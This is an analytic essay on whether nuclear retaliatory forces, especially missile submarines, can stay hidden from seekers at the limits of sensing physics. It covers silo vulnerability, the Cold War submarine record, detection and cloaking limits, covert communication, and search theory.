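# Hiders versus seekers at the limits of sensing physics

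## Whether a retaliatory force can always be hidden

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if enough of the retaliatory weapons would survive the attack. Strategists therefore distinguish a *first strike*, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's weapons before they can be used, from a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, neither can start a nuclear war without being ruined itself, a condition called *mutual assured destruction*. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, made "assured destruction" the standard for American deterrence, according to an account from the Naval Submarine League.

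Many of the weapons that states count on for retaliation survive because an enemy does not know where they are. The side that tries to hide such a force is the hider, and the side that tries to locate it, usually to destroy it, is the seeker. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a state could lose its second strike in three ways: an enemy might destroy the whole arsenal, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Hiding protects only against the first, so even a submarine that no one can find does not deter an enemy who can block its launch orders.

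### Why concealment carries more of the weight

A force can survive an attack through hardening, numbers or concealment. Hardening means putting missiles in reinforced silos, so that only a very close explosion destroys them. Numbers mean having more weapons, in more places, than an attacker can hit. Concealment means keeping the attacker from finding out where the weapons are.

Hardening silos has lost most of its value because missiles have become more accurate. The distance at which a warhead can wreck a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the miss distance helps the attacker as much as increasing the yield eightfold. In the mid-1980s, the best US ballistic missile had a median miss distance of 183 metres, according to Press (2023) in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. By 2010 the figure for US missiles was 90 to 120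 metres, and new fuzes that adjust the height of the explosion have since helped roughly as much as cutting it to 60 metres would. Press calculates that two Minuteman warheads aimed at one Russian silo had about a 79 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and now have about a 96 percent chance, even without the new fuzes. Out of 100 silos attacked this way, about 4 would now survive, compared with 21 in 1985. Planners also used to stop at two warheads per silo because the first explosions could wreck warheads arriving behind them, but better accuracy has loosened that limit.

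No one has tested these calculations in war. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, objected that the case for the vulnerability of American silos had assumed only the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, yield and reliability (GAO 1992). Still, it is hard to dispute that silos become more vulnerable as missile guidance improves, because they cannot move.

A larger force helps less than one might expect if the attacker knows every location, because the attacker can add warheads too. States with silos can also launch before the attack has finished landing, and the United States and Russia both keep silo missiles on high alert for this purpose. The missiles then don't have to survive the attack, but leaders must decide within minutes, based on a warning that might be wrong, whereas a concealed force lets them wait. Because each weapon is so destructive, Press points out that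 an attacker who misses even a few may face a catastrophe, so the seeker has to find almost all of them.

### How submarines became the standard hidden force

A fixed base is hard to keep hidden because a seeker needs to find it only once. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the United States could target Soviet bomber bases in the 1950s, even though most analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, believed that Soviet secrecy had put them out of reach. American interrogators had debriefed more than 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and the Air Force was already using their reports in its target lists. U-2 aircraft followed, and from 1960 the Corona satellites photographed the entire country.

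The alternative was to keep the weapons moving where cameras and radar could not see them. In 1960 the United States sent to sea its first nuclear-powered submarines carrying nuclear ballistic missiles (SSBNs). Six years later McNamara commissioned a study, STRAT-X, to compare ways that missiles could survive a first strike. It surveyed 124 schemes, including missiles on trucks, railcars and barges. According to Mendenhall's *Fluid Foundations* (2018), the final recommendations included two land-based and two sea-based systems, largely to keep peace between the services, but only the Navy's long-range underwater missile became a weapon, the Trident.

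The Navy's best argument was that radio waves and radar barely penetrate seawater, and only sound travels far enough through it to be of much use for long-range search. Mendenhall insists that this opacity is a material condition that new sensors can erode and new methods of hiding can restore, and that nuclear peace has depended on it although no one has shown that it must last. Advocates of small, mostly submarine-based arsenals have often not addressed whether it will. *Minimum Deterrence* (2014), a study the US Defense Department released, notes that their proposals take the survival of submarines for granted.

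### A lopsided record at sea

The Cold War put the assumption to a long practical test, and the two sides got different results.

American missile submarines apparently stayed hidden from the Soviet Union. GAO, which had access to classified data, reported that operational tests showed submerged SSBNs to be even harder to detect than generally understood. This is good evidence, but it does not prove that no Soviet vessel ever found one. Soviet attack submarines carried a device that supposedly followed another submarine's wake without sonar. GeoGarage (2017) describes the rumours about how it worked as contradictory, and the Pentagon classified the whole field of research.

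Whether a submarine is hidden depends on who is listening and with what equipment. At first, the United States could find its own boats. *The Third Battle* (Coté 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes an early patrol of the USS *George Washington*, the first American SSBN, in 1961. SOSUS, the US Navy's network of seabed listening devices, tracked the submarine continuously across the Atlantic to the United Kingdom. The Soviet Navy had no such network, so the submarine was practically invisible to it that year.

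American engineers responded to the embarrassment by testing their submarines against their own sensors and tracing each noise to a piece of machinery. In later attack submarines, they mounted the machinery on flexible rafts so that its vibration did not reach the hull. These changes made the new boats bigger, more expensive and a few knots slower.

Soviet boats were louder and started from a worse position. The missiles of the early classes had short ranges, so a submarine from the northern Soviet ports had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom before it could threaten the United States. SOSUS covered this gap. When it detected a submarine there, the Navy could send an attack submarine to follow it, in some cases, Coté writes, for the whole patrol. In March 1978 the USS *Batfish* met a Soviet missile submarine of the Yankee class in the Norwegian Sea and followed it for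 50 days. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* reports that the Soviet crew, as far as anyone knows, never noticed. Trailing so closely was risky, and in 1970 alone American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times.

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union changed how it hid its missile submarines. Its new Delta class carried missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, so the submarines could stay near home, protected by the rest of the fleet, in areas that Western navies called bastions. Much of that water was too shallow for SOSUS to detect submarines at long range. American submarines could still try to catch a Delta as it left port, and the Navy added ships that towed long strings of hydrophones closer to the bastions. Long and Green cite reports that the United States also tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which would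 have revealed the timing and tactics of patrols without relying on submarine noise.

It is less certain how well all this worked in the 1980s. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the middle of the decade, later recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines individually and had an attack submarine with those at sea. This is one commander's recollection, and many of the files needed to check it remain secret. American intentions were clearer. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985*, a 1986 Center for Naval Analyses memorandum, concluded that official statements since 1970 would lead any reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets.

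### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Finding" a submarine can mean any of four things. A seeker *detects* an object when a sensor registers that something is there. It *locates* the object when it knows the position well enough to aim a weapon. It *follows* the object when it keeps that knowledge current as the object moves. It can *destroy the whole force at once* only if it can attack every weapon, or nearly every one, before the survivors fire.

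Detecting a submarine is much easier than locating it. SOSUS could detect one hundreds of miles away but could not pinpoint it, so aircraft or other submarines had to search for it. The aircraft had the same problem at shorter range. Coté describes floating listening devices that picked up submarines tens of miles away, and occasionally hundreds, but gave little or no indication of direction. A diesel boat is noisy only while it runs its engines to charge its batteries, so crews often lost it before they could work out its position.

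How precisely a seeker must locate a target also depends on the weapon. Radio-intercept satellites of the kind Long and Green describe can place a transmitter only within an area several kilometres across. That is useless to a pilot with a conventional bomb, but a commander willing to cover the area with nuclear warheads could act on it. The most familiar case on the hiders' side is the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that the United States had not mapped the launchers' hiding places beforehand, as it tried to do with Soviet mobile missiles, and was not using nuclear weapons.

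Disarming a fleet is much harder than following one submarine. *Batfish* spent 77 days submerged to keep track of a single opponent. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in all by late 2022, and it wanted them for many other jobs. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment compares the task to finding every needle in a haystack at the same moment, with no margin for error. Even official goals could fall well short of that. In 1985, the Reagan administration ordered a capability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of Soviet mobile missiles. Long and Green, who make the strongest historical case for the seekers, claim only that American intelligence was much better than most experts believed. They take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked at any given date.

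### The question at technological maturity

The American success came partly from a lead in engineering. Robert Morse, the Navy's research chief, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the quieting of American submarines and that the Soviet Union would learn to do it too. Admiral E. B. Hooper, who directed the Navy's anti-submarine research, had also given Congress a geographic reason a year earlier for why American submarines could be safe while Soviet ones were not: "Geography is greatly in our favor." Geographic advantages such as the position of Iceland would remain after the Soviet Union caught up in engineering.

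*Technological maturity* is the state in which each side has nearly the best technology that physical law permits. Neither side can then win by inventing a better sensor or a quieter pump, though one may still be richer or have a better coastline. The outcome depends on physical law, cost and geography. Physical law sets the smallest trace an object can leave and how much noise surrounds it. Cost matters because a search method that works in principle may need more sensors than anyone can afford. Geography determines how much space the hider has and who controls it.

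The question is whether a hider at technological maturity can keep enough of its force unlocated, at all times and at a bearable cost, for the seeker to expect unacceptable retaliation. How much is enough depends on both numbers and resolve. The parties need not be states. An *AI faction* is an AI system, a group of AI systems, or a human group relying on them, that can fight as one party, and the definitions of first and second strike apply to it unchanged. This extension is an inference, since Lalwani and Winter-Levy, like nearly everyone who writes on the subject, discuss states that use AI. They argue that a state with far better AI still could not dominate a rival whose deterrent survived, but that it might if AI made the deterrent vulnerable.

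One possible answer is that hiders win. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Noise, jamming and decoys can disrupt every stage of a search, and sensors that might detect a submarine in distant waters are easier to install near its home waters, where they protect it. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, also thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

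Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms-control negotiator, gives the opposite answer, that seekers win. She argues that large numbers of cheap sensors, together with machine analysis of their data, will expose mobile missiles first and perhaps submarines later. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she expects all five of the long-established nuclear powers to lose their concealment at about the same time, 20 to 25 years after she wrote, because they are all in the same race. She and Stefanick both assume that the major powers will acquire similar sensors, but they disagree about whom that helps. Their forecasts cover decades rather than technological maturity, which has no date, so either could be right about the 2040s and wrong about the limits of sensing.

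There may also be no single answer. Seawater blocks radar and air does not, while a working spacecraft has to shed heat, which stands out against a cold sky. The hider's activity may matter as much as its location. A submarine in port is visible from orbit, as Stefanick grants, and a missile crew that has kept its launcher out of sight for weeks may reveal the position by reporting it over the radio.

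## Physical limits on detecting a signal and on suppressing one

A seeker's sensor, such as a thermal camera, hydrophone or radar, measures the sum of three things: the target's *signature* (any physical effect, such as heat, sound or a magnetic disturbance, that distinguishes it from its surroundings), the *background* (natural or man-made signals from the environment) and the instrument's own noise. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the power of the signature divided by the combined power of the background and the instrument noise. Engineers often give it in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

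### Misses, false alarms and time

The simplest way to find a weak signal is to observe for longer. Noise varies randomly, while a steady signal shifts every measurement in the same direction, so averaging many measurements reduces the noise but keeps the signal. A sensor with bandwidth B observing for a time τ makes about M = Bτ independent measurements.

How much repeated measurements help depends on what the seeker knows. A radar operator knows the shape of the transmitted pulse and can line up the echoes before adding them, so the combined signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to the number of measurements, M. *Analytical Performance Evaluation of Quantum Radar Architectures* (Allahverdi and Motazedifard, 2026) gives the condition for detection as M times the ratio of echo power to noise power exceeding a threshold. A passive listener who does not know the waveform can only check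 whether the total energy is higher than noise alone would likely produce. The excess energy grows with M, but the random fluctuations grow with √M, so listening a hundred times as long reveals a signal only ten times weaker. In practice the target also moves, which limits how long a seeker can add measurements of the same spot.

The seeker must still choose a threshold, the reading above which it reports a target. A low threshold produces *false alarms*, reports of a target where there is none, and a high one produces misses. Suppose a target raises the reading, on average, by four standard deviations of the noise, and the noise follows the usual bell curve. With the threshold at two standard deviations, the seeker misses 2.3 percent of targets and raises a false alarm in 2.3 percent of empty places. At three, misses rise to 16 percent and false alarms fall to 0.13 percent. At four, the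 seeker misses half the targets, with a false-alarm rate of 0.003 percent. The seeker needs very low false-alarm rates because almost everywhere it looks is empty. Across a million empty patches of sea, the three thresholds give about 23,000, 1,350 and 32 false alarms.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out a rule that misses as few targets as possible for a given false-alarm rate. The seeker computes how much likelier the data would be with a target present than without one, and reports a target when that ratio passes a fixed value. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses a standard result that limits even this rule. The probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed target always add up to at least 1 − V, where V measures how much the readings with a target differ statistically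 from the readings without one. V is 0 when the two are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap.

This limits what better software can do. Gottemoeller expects machine analysis to expose hidden forces. Such analysis can bring a seeker down to the floor, and today's systems may be well above it, but only different data can lower the floor. Stefanick likewise thinks that signal processing cannot in general make up for a quieter submarine and a louder sea.

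### When a better instrument stops helping

Sensor noise and background need different remedies. If the two are equally strong, eliminating the sensor noise halves the total, and no further improvement to the instrument will help. Even a perfect radar receiver would collect thermal noise from its surroundings. Allahverdi and Motazedifard calculate that at 10 gigahertz, a common radar frequency, surroundings at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C) supply about 624 photons of this noise per *mode*, which is roughly one independent measurement.

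Detection then improves with a closer sensor, a larger one, or more of them. Moving closer strengthens the signature without changing the background. A larger antenna or telescope gathers more of the signature but no more background, because it views a narrower patch of the surroundings. Several sensors can average out backgrounds that differ from place to place, or subtract one that they share.

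Spacecraft designers limit interference from the craft's own magnetic field by mounting magnetometers away from the hull and using more than one. Bennett, Vyhnalek and colleagues (2021), in *Precision Magnetometers for Aerospace Applications*, describe how the Cassini probe to Saturn carried one magnetometer at the end of an 11-metre boom and another halfway along it. The spacecraft's field weakened between the two positions, so scientists could separate it from the planet's field. A more precise magnetometer on the hull would mostly have given a more precise measurement of the spacecraft's own field.

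### How far extra sensitivity reaches

A sensor's range grows more slowly than its sensitivity, by an amount that depends on how the signal weakens with distance. The table assumes that the sensor detects a signal a thousand times weaker, with the same rates of misses and false alarms. An *absorption length* is the distance over which the medium cuts the signal by a factor of about 2.7.

| How the signal falls with distance R | Typical case | Range after a thousandfold gain | Gain that doubles the range |
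|---|---|---|---|
| 1/R² | Light, heat or sound spreading from a source in open space | About 32 times as far | 4 times |
| 1/R³ | Steady magnetic field of a compact object | 10 times as far | 8 times |
| 1/R⁴ | Radar or sonar echo | 5.6 times as far | 16 times |
| Exponential absorption | Light or radio in seawater | About 7 absorption lengths farther | About 150 times at 5 absorption lengths, 22,000 times at 10 |

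An echo weakens so fast with distance because the outgoing pulse's intensity falls as 1/R² and the reflection spreads again on the way back. In an example worked out by Allahverdi and Motazedifard, a model radar transmits one milliwatt at a target with a reflecting area of half a square metre. Lowering the detection threshold by a factor of a million raises the range from about 80 metres to about 2.5 kilometres, a factor of only 31. They expect the lower threshold to come from single-photon detectors combined with the processing methods of photon-counting lidar. Most of the reduction would have to come from the processing, since the detector cannot remove the thermal photons.

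Observing for longer is an equally inefficient way to extend range, because doubling the range takes sixteen times as long for both a passive listener and a radar. A passive listener's sensitivity grows with the square root of time, and its range with the square root of sensitivity. A radar's sensitivity grows in proportion to time, but its range grows only with the fourth root of sensitivity.

Absorption limits range even more than spreading does, unless the absorption length is very long. For air at 10 gigahertz, Allahverdi and Motazedifard use a loss of 0.007 dB per kilometre, which makes one absorption length about 620 kilometres, so spreading matters much more than absorption over most radar ranges. In seawater, the absorption length for radar is far less than a metre. Because an echo crosses the water twice, a radar a thousand times more sensitive would reach only about three and a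 half absorption lengths deeper, which is not enough to detect a submarine at depth.

The table also applies to the hider. A submarine builder who cuts a signature a thousandfold shrinks the detection range by the same factor of 32, 10 or 5.6, or by seven absorption lengths. These scaling laws therefore favour neither side, although they make each successive kilometre of range harder to gain or deny.

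### Quantum limits and quantum radar

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for an instrument's noise. Even a perfectly steady light source delivers photons at random times, so a count that averages N photons fluctuates by about √N. With no background, a few photons would be enough to detect a signal. If a seeker expects three photons on average, the chance that none arrives is 5 percent, and if it expects five, the chance is less than 1 percent. Detecting visible light in the dark comes close to this case, because objects at room temperature emit practically none of it. Microwave photons carry roughly a hundred-thousandth as much energy, and warm surroundings emit many of them. Laboratory detectors can already register single microwave photons, and Allahverdi and Motazedifard cite one with an efficiency of 80 percent and fewer than 30 false counts a second. Outside the laboratory, background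 photons would limit such a detector far more than its remaining imperfections would.

Magnetometers have more room to improve. The fluxgate magnetometers on most space missions can detect about 10 picotesla in a one-second measurement, according to Bennett and colleagues, who also plot approximate limits for newer types, such as the random noise from a finite number of atoms. Physicists compare such devices by their *energy resolution*, which is the magnetic energy equivalent to the noise within the sensor's volume, multiplied by the measuring time. In several well-studied types this is close to ħ, Planck's constant divided by 2π. Some designs do better, so ħ is a useful benchmark rather than a universal limit. A sensor of one cubic centimetre at the benchmark could detect about 0.02 femtotesla in a second, some 600,000 times less than the fluxgate can. Because the field of a compact object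 falls as the cube of distance, this gain would multiply the detection range by only about 85, and even that would require a background quieter than the natural fluctuations of the Earth's field.

*Quantum illumination* is the best-known proposal for detecting a target despite background noise. The transmitter creates pairs of entangled signals, whose fluctuations match more closely than those of any ordinary pair. It sends one signal from each pair toward the target and keeps the other, and a receiver compares what comes back with the signal that was kept. *Quantum illumination with Gaussian states* (Tan and Shapiro, 2008) showed that this helps even when loss and noise have destroyed the entanglement by the time the signal returns.

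An entangled system needs exactly a quarter as many modes as one using ordinary laser-like light to reach the same reliability, an advantage of 6 dB. This follows from the bounds on the probability of error given in *Advances in Quantum Radar and Quantum LiDAR* (2023), which fall as exp(−MηN_S/4N_B) with laser-like light and as exp(−MηN_S/N_B) with entangled light. Here M is the number of modes sent, η is the small fraction of the signal that returns, and N_S and N_B are the average numbers of signal and background photons per mode. Range grows with the fourth root of the advantage, so a factor of four multiplies it by about 1.4. According to the review *Quantum Illumination and Quantum Radar* (2023), no other entangled state does better in this regime, so the figure should still hold at technological maturity.

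The full 6 dB gain is difficult to achieve because it requires a joint measurement on all the returned signals and their stored partners, and a radar cannot time that measurement correctly until the target's distance is known. *Performance analysis for high-dimensional Bell-state quantum illumination* (2024) puts the gain in experiments at about 20 percent in signal-to-noise ratio, which increases range by less than 5 percent.

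Power is the larger obstacle. Quantum radar has an advantage only when the transmitter sends much less than one photon per mode. At 10 gigahertz, a transmitter that spreads a tenth of a photon per mode over a bandwidth of one gigahertz radiates less than a trillionth of a milliwatt. An ordinary one-milliwatt radar radiates over a trillion times as much and, other things being equal, reaches more than a thousand times as far. Karakoç, Ersoy and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Radar*, still see the field turning into a practical technology, and Allahverdi and Motazedifard think a range of a few kilometres is possible with present equipment. Neither would matter much to a force hiding in an ocean or in space. *Quantum Information Processing, Sensing and Communications* (2024) lists as a myth the idea that quantum radar could track stealth aircraft over thousands of kilometres.

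### Why an active sensor gives itself away

A target can listen for the pulses that a radar or active sonar sends out. Each pulse travels only one way to reach the target but must return to reach the seeker, so the target has the easier task. If the target has a reflecting area σ and is at distance R, and both sides have equal antennas, the target collects 4πR²/σ times as much power as the seeker gets back. At 100 kilometres, with a reflecting area of one square metre, that is about 126 billion times as much.

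One way the seeker can compensate is to spread its pulse over a wide band and a long time. It can still recognise the echo because it knows the waveform, which the listener does not. Suppose the seeker therefore needs only a millionth of the received power that the listener needs, and the listener's antenna has a thousandth of the area. A radar that detects the target at 100 kilometres could still be detected by the listener at about 1,100 kilometres, if the horizon did not intervene. At short range the advantage reverses. Under the same assumptions, a radar with its power reduced so that it detects targets only within nine kilometres would detect the target before the target detected it.

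An active search reveals to the hider that someone is looking and roughly from where, and exposes the transmitter to attack. A seeker can limit the damage by putting the transmitter on an expendable vehicle and keeping silent receivers elsewhere. Passive sensors avoid the problem because, as Stefanick notes of sonar, listening produces nothing for the other side to detect.

### What energy conservation forces a hider to emit

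A hider's engines, reactors and computers eventually turn nearly all the energy they consume into heat. No vehicle can store heat indefinitely, so in the long run it must release heat as fast as it produces it. Energy conservation fixes the total heat released but not its direction or timing. A hider may be able to beam the heat away from observers, and a tank of coolant can absorb it for a while.

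Unlike with heat, no physical law requires a machine to convert any particular share of its power into sound. With better versions of the American rafts, a submarine builder could in principle keep reducing the sound that escapes while the heat output stayed the same. A steady magnetic field takes no power to maintain, and coils can cancel much of it.

A vehicle moving steadily through water must also give the water momentum, pushing it backward to overcome drag. This disturbs the water, though the disturbance may fade before anyone can measure it. A coasting spacecraft, by contrast, does not push on anything. The easiest object to hide consumes no power, stays at the temperature of its surroundings and does not move. A dormant weapon can meet these conditions much more easily than a crewed vehicle.

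### Cloaks

Even an object that emits nothing disturbs the waves that hit it. A coating that absorbs radar or sonar pulses weakens the echo, but the object still casts a shadow that a receiver on the far side might detect. A cloak is meant to remove both the echo and the shadow by guiding waves around the object or cancelling the waves it scatters.

Cloaks of this kind work at the wavelengths they are designed for. Monticone and Alù (2013), in *Do Cloaked Objects Really Scatter Less?*, examined their effect at all other wavelengths. Their argument starts from a known rule about objects that are linear (the response is proportional to the wave), passive (the object has no energy supply of its own) and causal (the object does not respond before the wave arrives). The power such an object removes from passing waves, summed over every wavelength, depends only on how strongly it responds to constant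 electric and magnetic fields. Adding ordinary material around an object always increases that response, so a cloak made of such material must increase the sum. If it suppresses scattering in one band, it increases scattering by a larger amount elsewhere in the spectrum.

Monticone and Alù calculated how much three common cloak designs increase the total scattering from tiny spheres. The increase ranged from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 20. In a simulation with a short pulse, which contains many wavelengths, the cloaked sphere scattered far more than the bare one. They expect similar bounds for acoustic cloaks.

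The theorem has exceptions. Materials that repel constant magnetic fields strongly enough, above all superconductors, can lower the total by at most 75 percent. The bound may also not apply to active cloaks, which have their own power supply, or to nonlinear ones.

It is also less useful to a seeker than it sounds, because the sum covers every wavelength, including many that the air or the sea absorbs and many at which nobody has a sensor. A hider who knew the seeker's equipment could try to push the extra scattering into those bands. That would be much harder against a seeker with broadband sensors at technological maturity.

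Cloaks have shown only modest measured performance so far. *Bistatic scattering characterization of a three-dimensional broadband cloaking structure* describes a 2011 experiment in which a cloak around a metal cylinder 30 millimetres across cut total scattering by about 70 percent at best, and by more than half over a frequency band about 20 percent wide. If the echo toward a radar fell by the same 70 percent, the detection range would shrink by only about a quarter. Cloaks of this kind also do not remove the heat that the object produces.

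### Sending a message without being noticed

A hidden force may also need to communicate, which is subject to a precise limit called the *square-root law*. In the standard setting, Alice wants to send Bob a message while Willie, the warden, tries to detect whether she is transmitting at all. Encryption does not help her, because the mere existence of a signal gives her away.

*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains the law in terms of random fluctuations. Suppose Alice has n chances to send a symbol, and the noise at Willie's receiver has average power σ² during each one. When Alice is silent, Willie measures a total energy of about nσ², give or take a multiple of σ²√n. If Alice adds less energy than that fluctuation, Willie cannot tell her signal from ordinary noise. If she adds much more, he can detect her with a simple energy meter, provided he knows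 the noise level. Her total energy can therefore grow only in proportion to √n, and so can the number of bits that reach Bob.

The proof in the 2012 paper assumes that Alice and Bob share a secret beforehand and that Willie's receiver has some noise. The paper also shows that if Alice tries to send bits faster than the √n limit allows, then over a long enough transmission either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob will be unable to read the message reliably.

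*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) derives the exact constant for long transmissions when Bob and Willie receive the same signal. A channel one megahertz wide provides a hundred million channel uses in 50 seconds. Suppose Willie's false-alarm and miss probabilities must add up to at least 0.9, where blind guessing gives 1. If he accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, he will then catch at most 15 percent of transmissions. Under this limit, Alice can send about 2,040 bits in the 50 seconds, or some 250 characters of text, with a signal power about 1/35,000 of the noise power. With a signal as strong as the noise, the same channel could carry 50 million bits in that time.

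Each further transmission raises the chance of detection, because Willie can combine everything he has recorded. A hundred times as many channel uses permit only ten times as many bits, so the average number of bits per use falls toward zero as the number of uses grows. A missile crew could still report its position now and then, but could not stream video. The limit applies only to sending, so it does not affect a crew that only listens for a launch order.

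Alice can send more without being detected if Willie knows less. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that she can sustain a constant rate when he is unsure of the noise level at his receiver. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) analyses a second case, in which she gains because he does not know when to listen. If she transmits for a few seconds at a time he does not know, he has to search the whole day, which creates many more chances of a false alarm.

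The theorem is about messages, but much the same arithmetic applies to a pump or a warm hull. A steady leak adds energy in proportion to time, while the fluctuations of the background grow only with the square root of time. If the background is perfectly known and the hider stays put, the seeker will eventually detect any steady leak. If the seeker knows the average background only to within 1 percent, after about 20,000 independent measurements the remaining uncertainty comes from that 1 percent and not from chance. Measuring for longer will not reveal a leak weaker than 1 percent of the background, unless it has a recognisable pattern, such as a steady tone. A seeker therefore gains as much from mapping the background as from building better sensors, and a hider gains from places where the background keeps changing.

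### No general theorem for either side

A theorem in the seeker's favour would have to show that every useful weapon has a signature that some affordable sensor can pick out. A dormant weapon is a counterexample in principle if it is at the temperature of its surroundings and in a medium that absorbs most of the waves a seeker could send. A theorem in the hider's favour would have to show that engineers can always push a signature below the background. They can't do this for a vehicle that runs a reactor in front of a cold, well-mapped sky with sensors on every side, because the vehicle must release its waste heat in some direction.

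Which side wins thus depends on how much power the hider's mission requires, how predictable the background is, and how quickly the medium weakens the signal. All three would still matter at technological maturity, and so would price. If a signal falls as 1/R², a hider who makes the signature four times weaker halves each sensor's range, and the seeker then needs about four times as many sensors to cover the same area of sea. Whether this is worthwhile for the hider depends on the cost of the quieting and the price of the sensors.

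## Searching a large volume and keeping track of what is found

A sensor that can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away covers about 314 square kilometres at a time. Russia's missile submarines probably patrol some 3 million square kilometres of sea, by Stefanick's rough estimate, nearly 10,000 times that area. Finding them therefore depends on having enough sensors, or enough time to move a few of them around, as well as on detection range. The seeker also has to keep track of each submarine it finds while it looks for the rest.

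### Random search

An idealized searcher detects everything within a fixed distance of its path and nothing beyond. If the target stays still, one complete sweep of the area in parallel lanes is certain to find it. A moving target, however, may move into a lane that the searcher has already covered.

The usual formula for this case comes from Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who studied submarine hunting for the US Navy during the Second World War:

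P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

P is the probability that the searcher has found the target by time t, v is the searcher's speed, and A is the area that contains the target. The sweep width, w, is the width of the strip that the searcher covers, which is twice the detection range.

*Modeling a Random Search* (Shubert, 1975) derives the formula by assuming that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area and that the searcher's path is random enough for its separate stretches to count as independent attempts. If the path, which has length vt, is divided into n equal stretches, each sweeps an area of wvt/n and so has a chance of wvt/(nA) of including the target. The chance that all of them miss is (1 − wvt/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−wvt/A) as n grows. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives the formula.

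One exhaustive sweep takes a time T = A/(wv), so the exponent is −t/T. After one sweep time, a random search has only a 63 percent chance of having found a moving target. The probability never reaches 100 percent, but it reaches 95 percent after T × ln 20, or about three sweep times, and 99 percent after T × ln 100, or about 4.6 sweep times.

Shubert objects that the derivation contradicts itself because it needs very short stretches to be independent of one another, but a vehicle cannot jump, so its position now restricts where it can be a moment later. In his one-dimensional model, the searcher moves like a diffusing particle, and the average search time grows with the square of the region's length instead of in proportion to it. A competent crew would not search this way, so Koopman's formula is still a reasonable estimate for an efficient searcher and an unpredictable target.

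Stefanick applies it to a campaign against five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. Ten attack submarines search for them, two in each of five separate patrol regions whose boundaries they know. Each searcher moves at 10 kilometres an hour, detects everything within 10 kilometres and never has a false alarm. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they move, the chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after about 180 days, when each target has a 95 percent chance of having been found.

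These assumptions favour the seeker. For example, they leave out the time it takes to investigate false alarms. If a searcher meets one false alarm every ten hours of searching and spends ten hours on each, the search takes twice as long.

A seeker with less time can compensate by using more searchers. To have a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine within one day, without knowing the separate patrol regions, the seeker would need about 1,900 of Stefanick's searchers instead of ten.

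### Searching after a lost contact

A seeker who has just lost a target at least knows where to start. If the target can travel at speed U, then after a time s it must be somewhere in a circle of radius Us. Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, examines a standard formula for this situation. In a short interval ds the searcher covers an area wv ds out of a circle of area πU²s², and adding up these fractions from the start of the search, at time τ, to its end, at time t, gives

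P = 1 − exp[−(wv/πU²)(1/τ − 1/t)]

However long the search lasts, P cannot rise above 1 − exp(−wv/(πU²τ)), because the circle grows faster than the searcher can cover it. Suppose the target flees at 10 kilometres an hour, while the searcher moves at 20 kilometres an hour and sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide. If the searcher arrives two hours late, its chance of finding the target again is at most 47 percent. If it arrives six hours late, the limit is 19 percent. Fleeing faster lowers the limit, although a faster submarine also makes more noise.

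Washburn tested the formula on officer-students, who steered a pursuer and an evader around a screen with joysticks. The results roughly matched it in three of the four set-ups, but in the fourth the pursuers did much worse than predicted. One pursuer spiralled outward several times before realising that the evader had gone back to the centre and stayed there.

### From contacts to tracks

To follow a submarine force, the seeker must repeatedly find every submarine in it and match each detection to the right one. Each detection produces a *contact*, a report with a time, an estimated position and an *area of uncertainty*, the region that probably contains the target. This area can be large from the start. *Undersea Warfare in the 21st Century* (Andrade Santos, 2026) reports that the American SOSUS network, at its peak, could place a submarine only within a circle about 97 kilometres in radius,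 an area of nearly 30,000 square kilometres.

The area that could contain a submarine grows until the next contact. Suppose a sensor locates a submarine to within 5 kilometres, and the submarine can move at 10 kilometres an hour in any direction. The area is about 700 square kilometres after an hour and about 49,000 after 12 hours.

A *track* is a chain of contacts that a single moving object could have produced. When new contacts arrive, the tracking program must decide which of them, if any, continues each track. This step, called association, becomes harder as the area where the submarine could be grows, because a larger area contains more false alarms. With the middle of the three detection thresholds discussed earlier, and patches of sea measuring one square kilometre, each look produces 1,350 false alarms per million square kilometres. At that rate, the area contains about one false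 contact on average after an hour and about 66 after 12 hours. The strictest threshold would reduce the 66 to one or two, but the sensor would then miss the submarine half the time, and the area would keep growing until the next detection.

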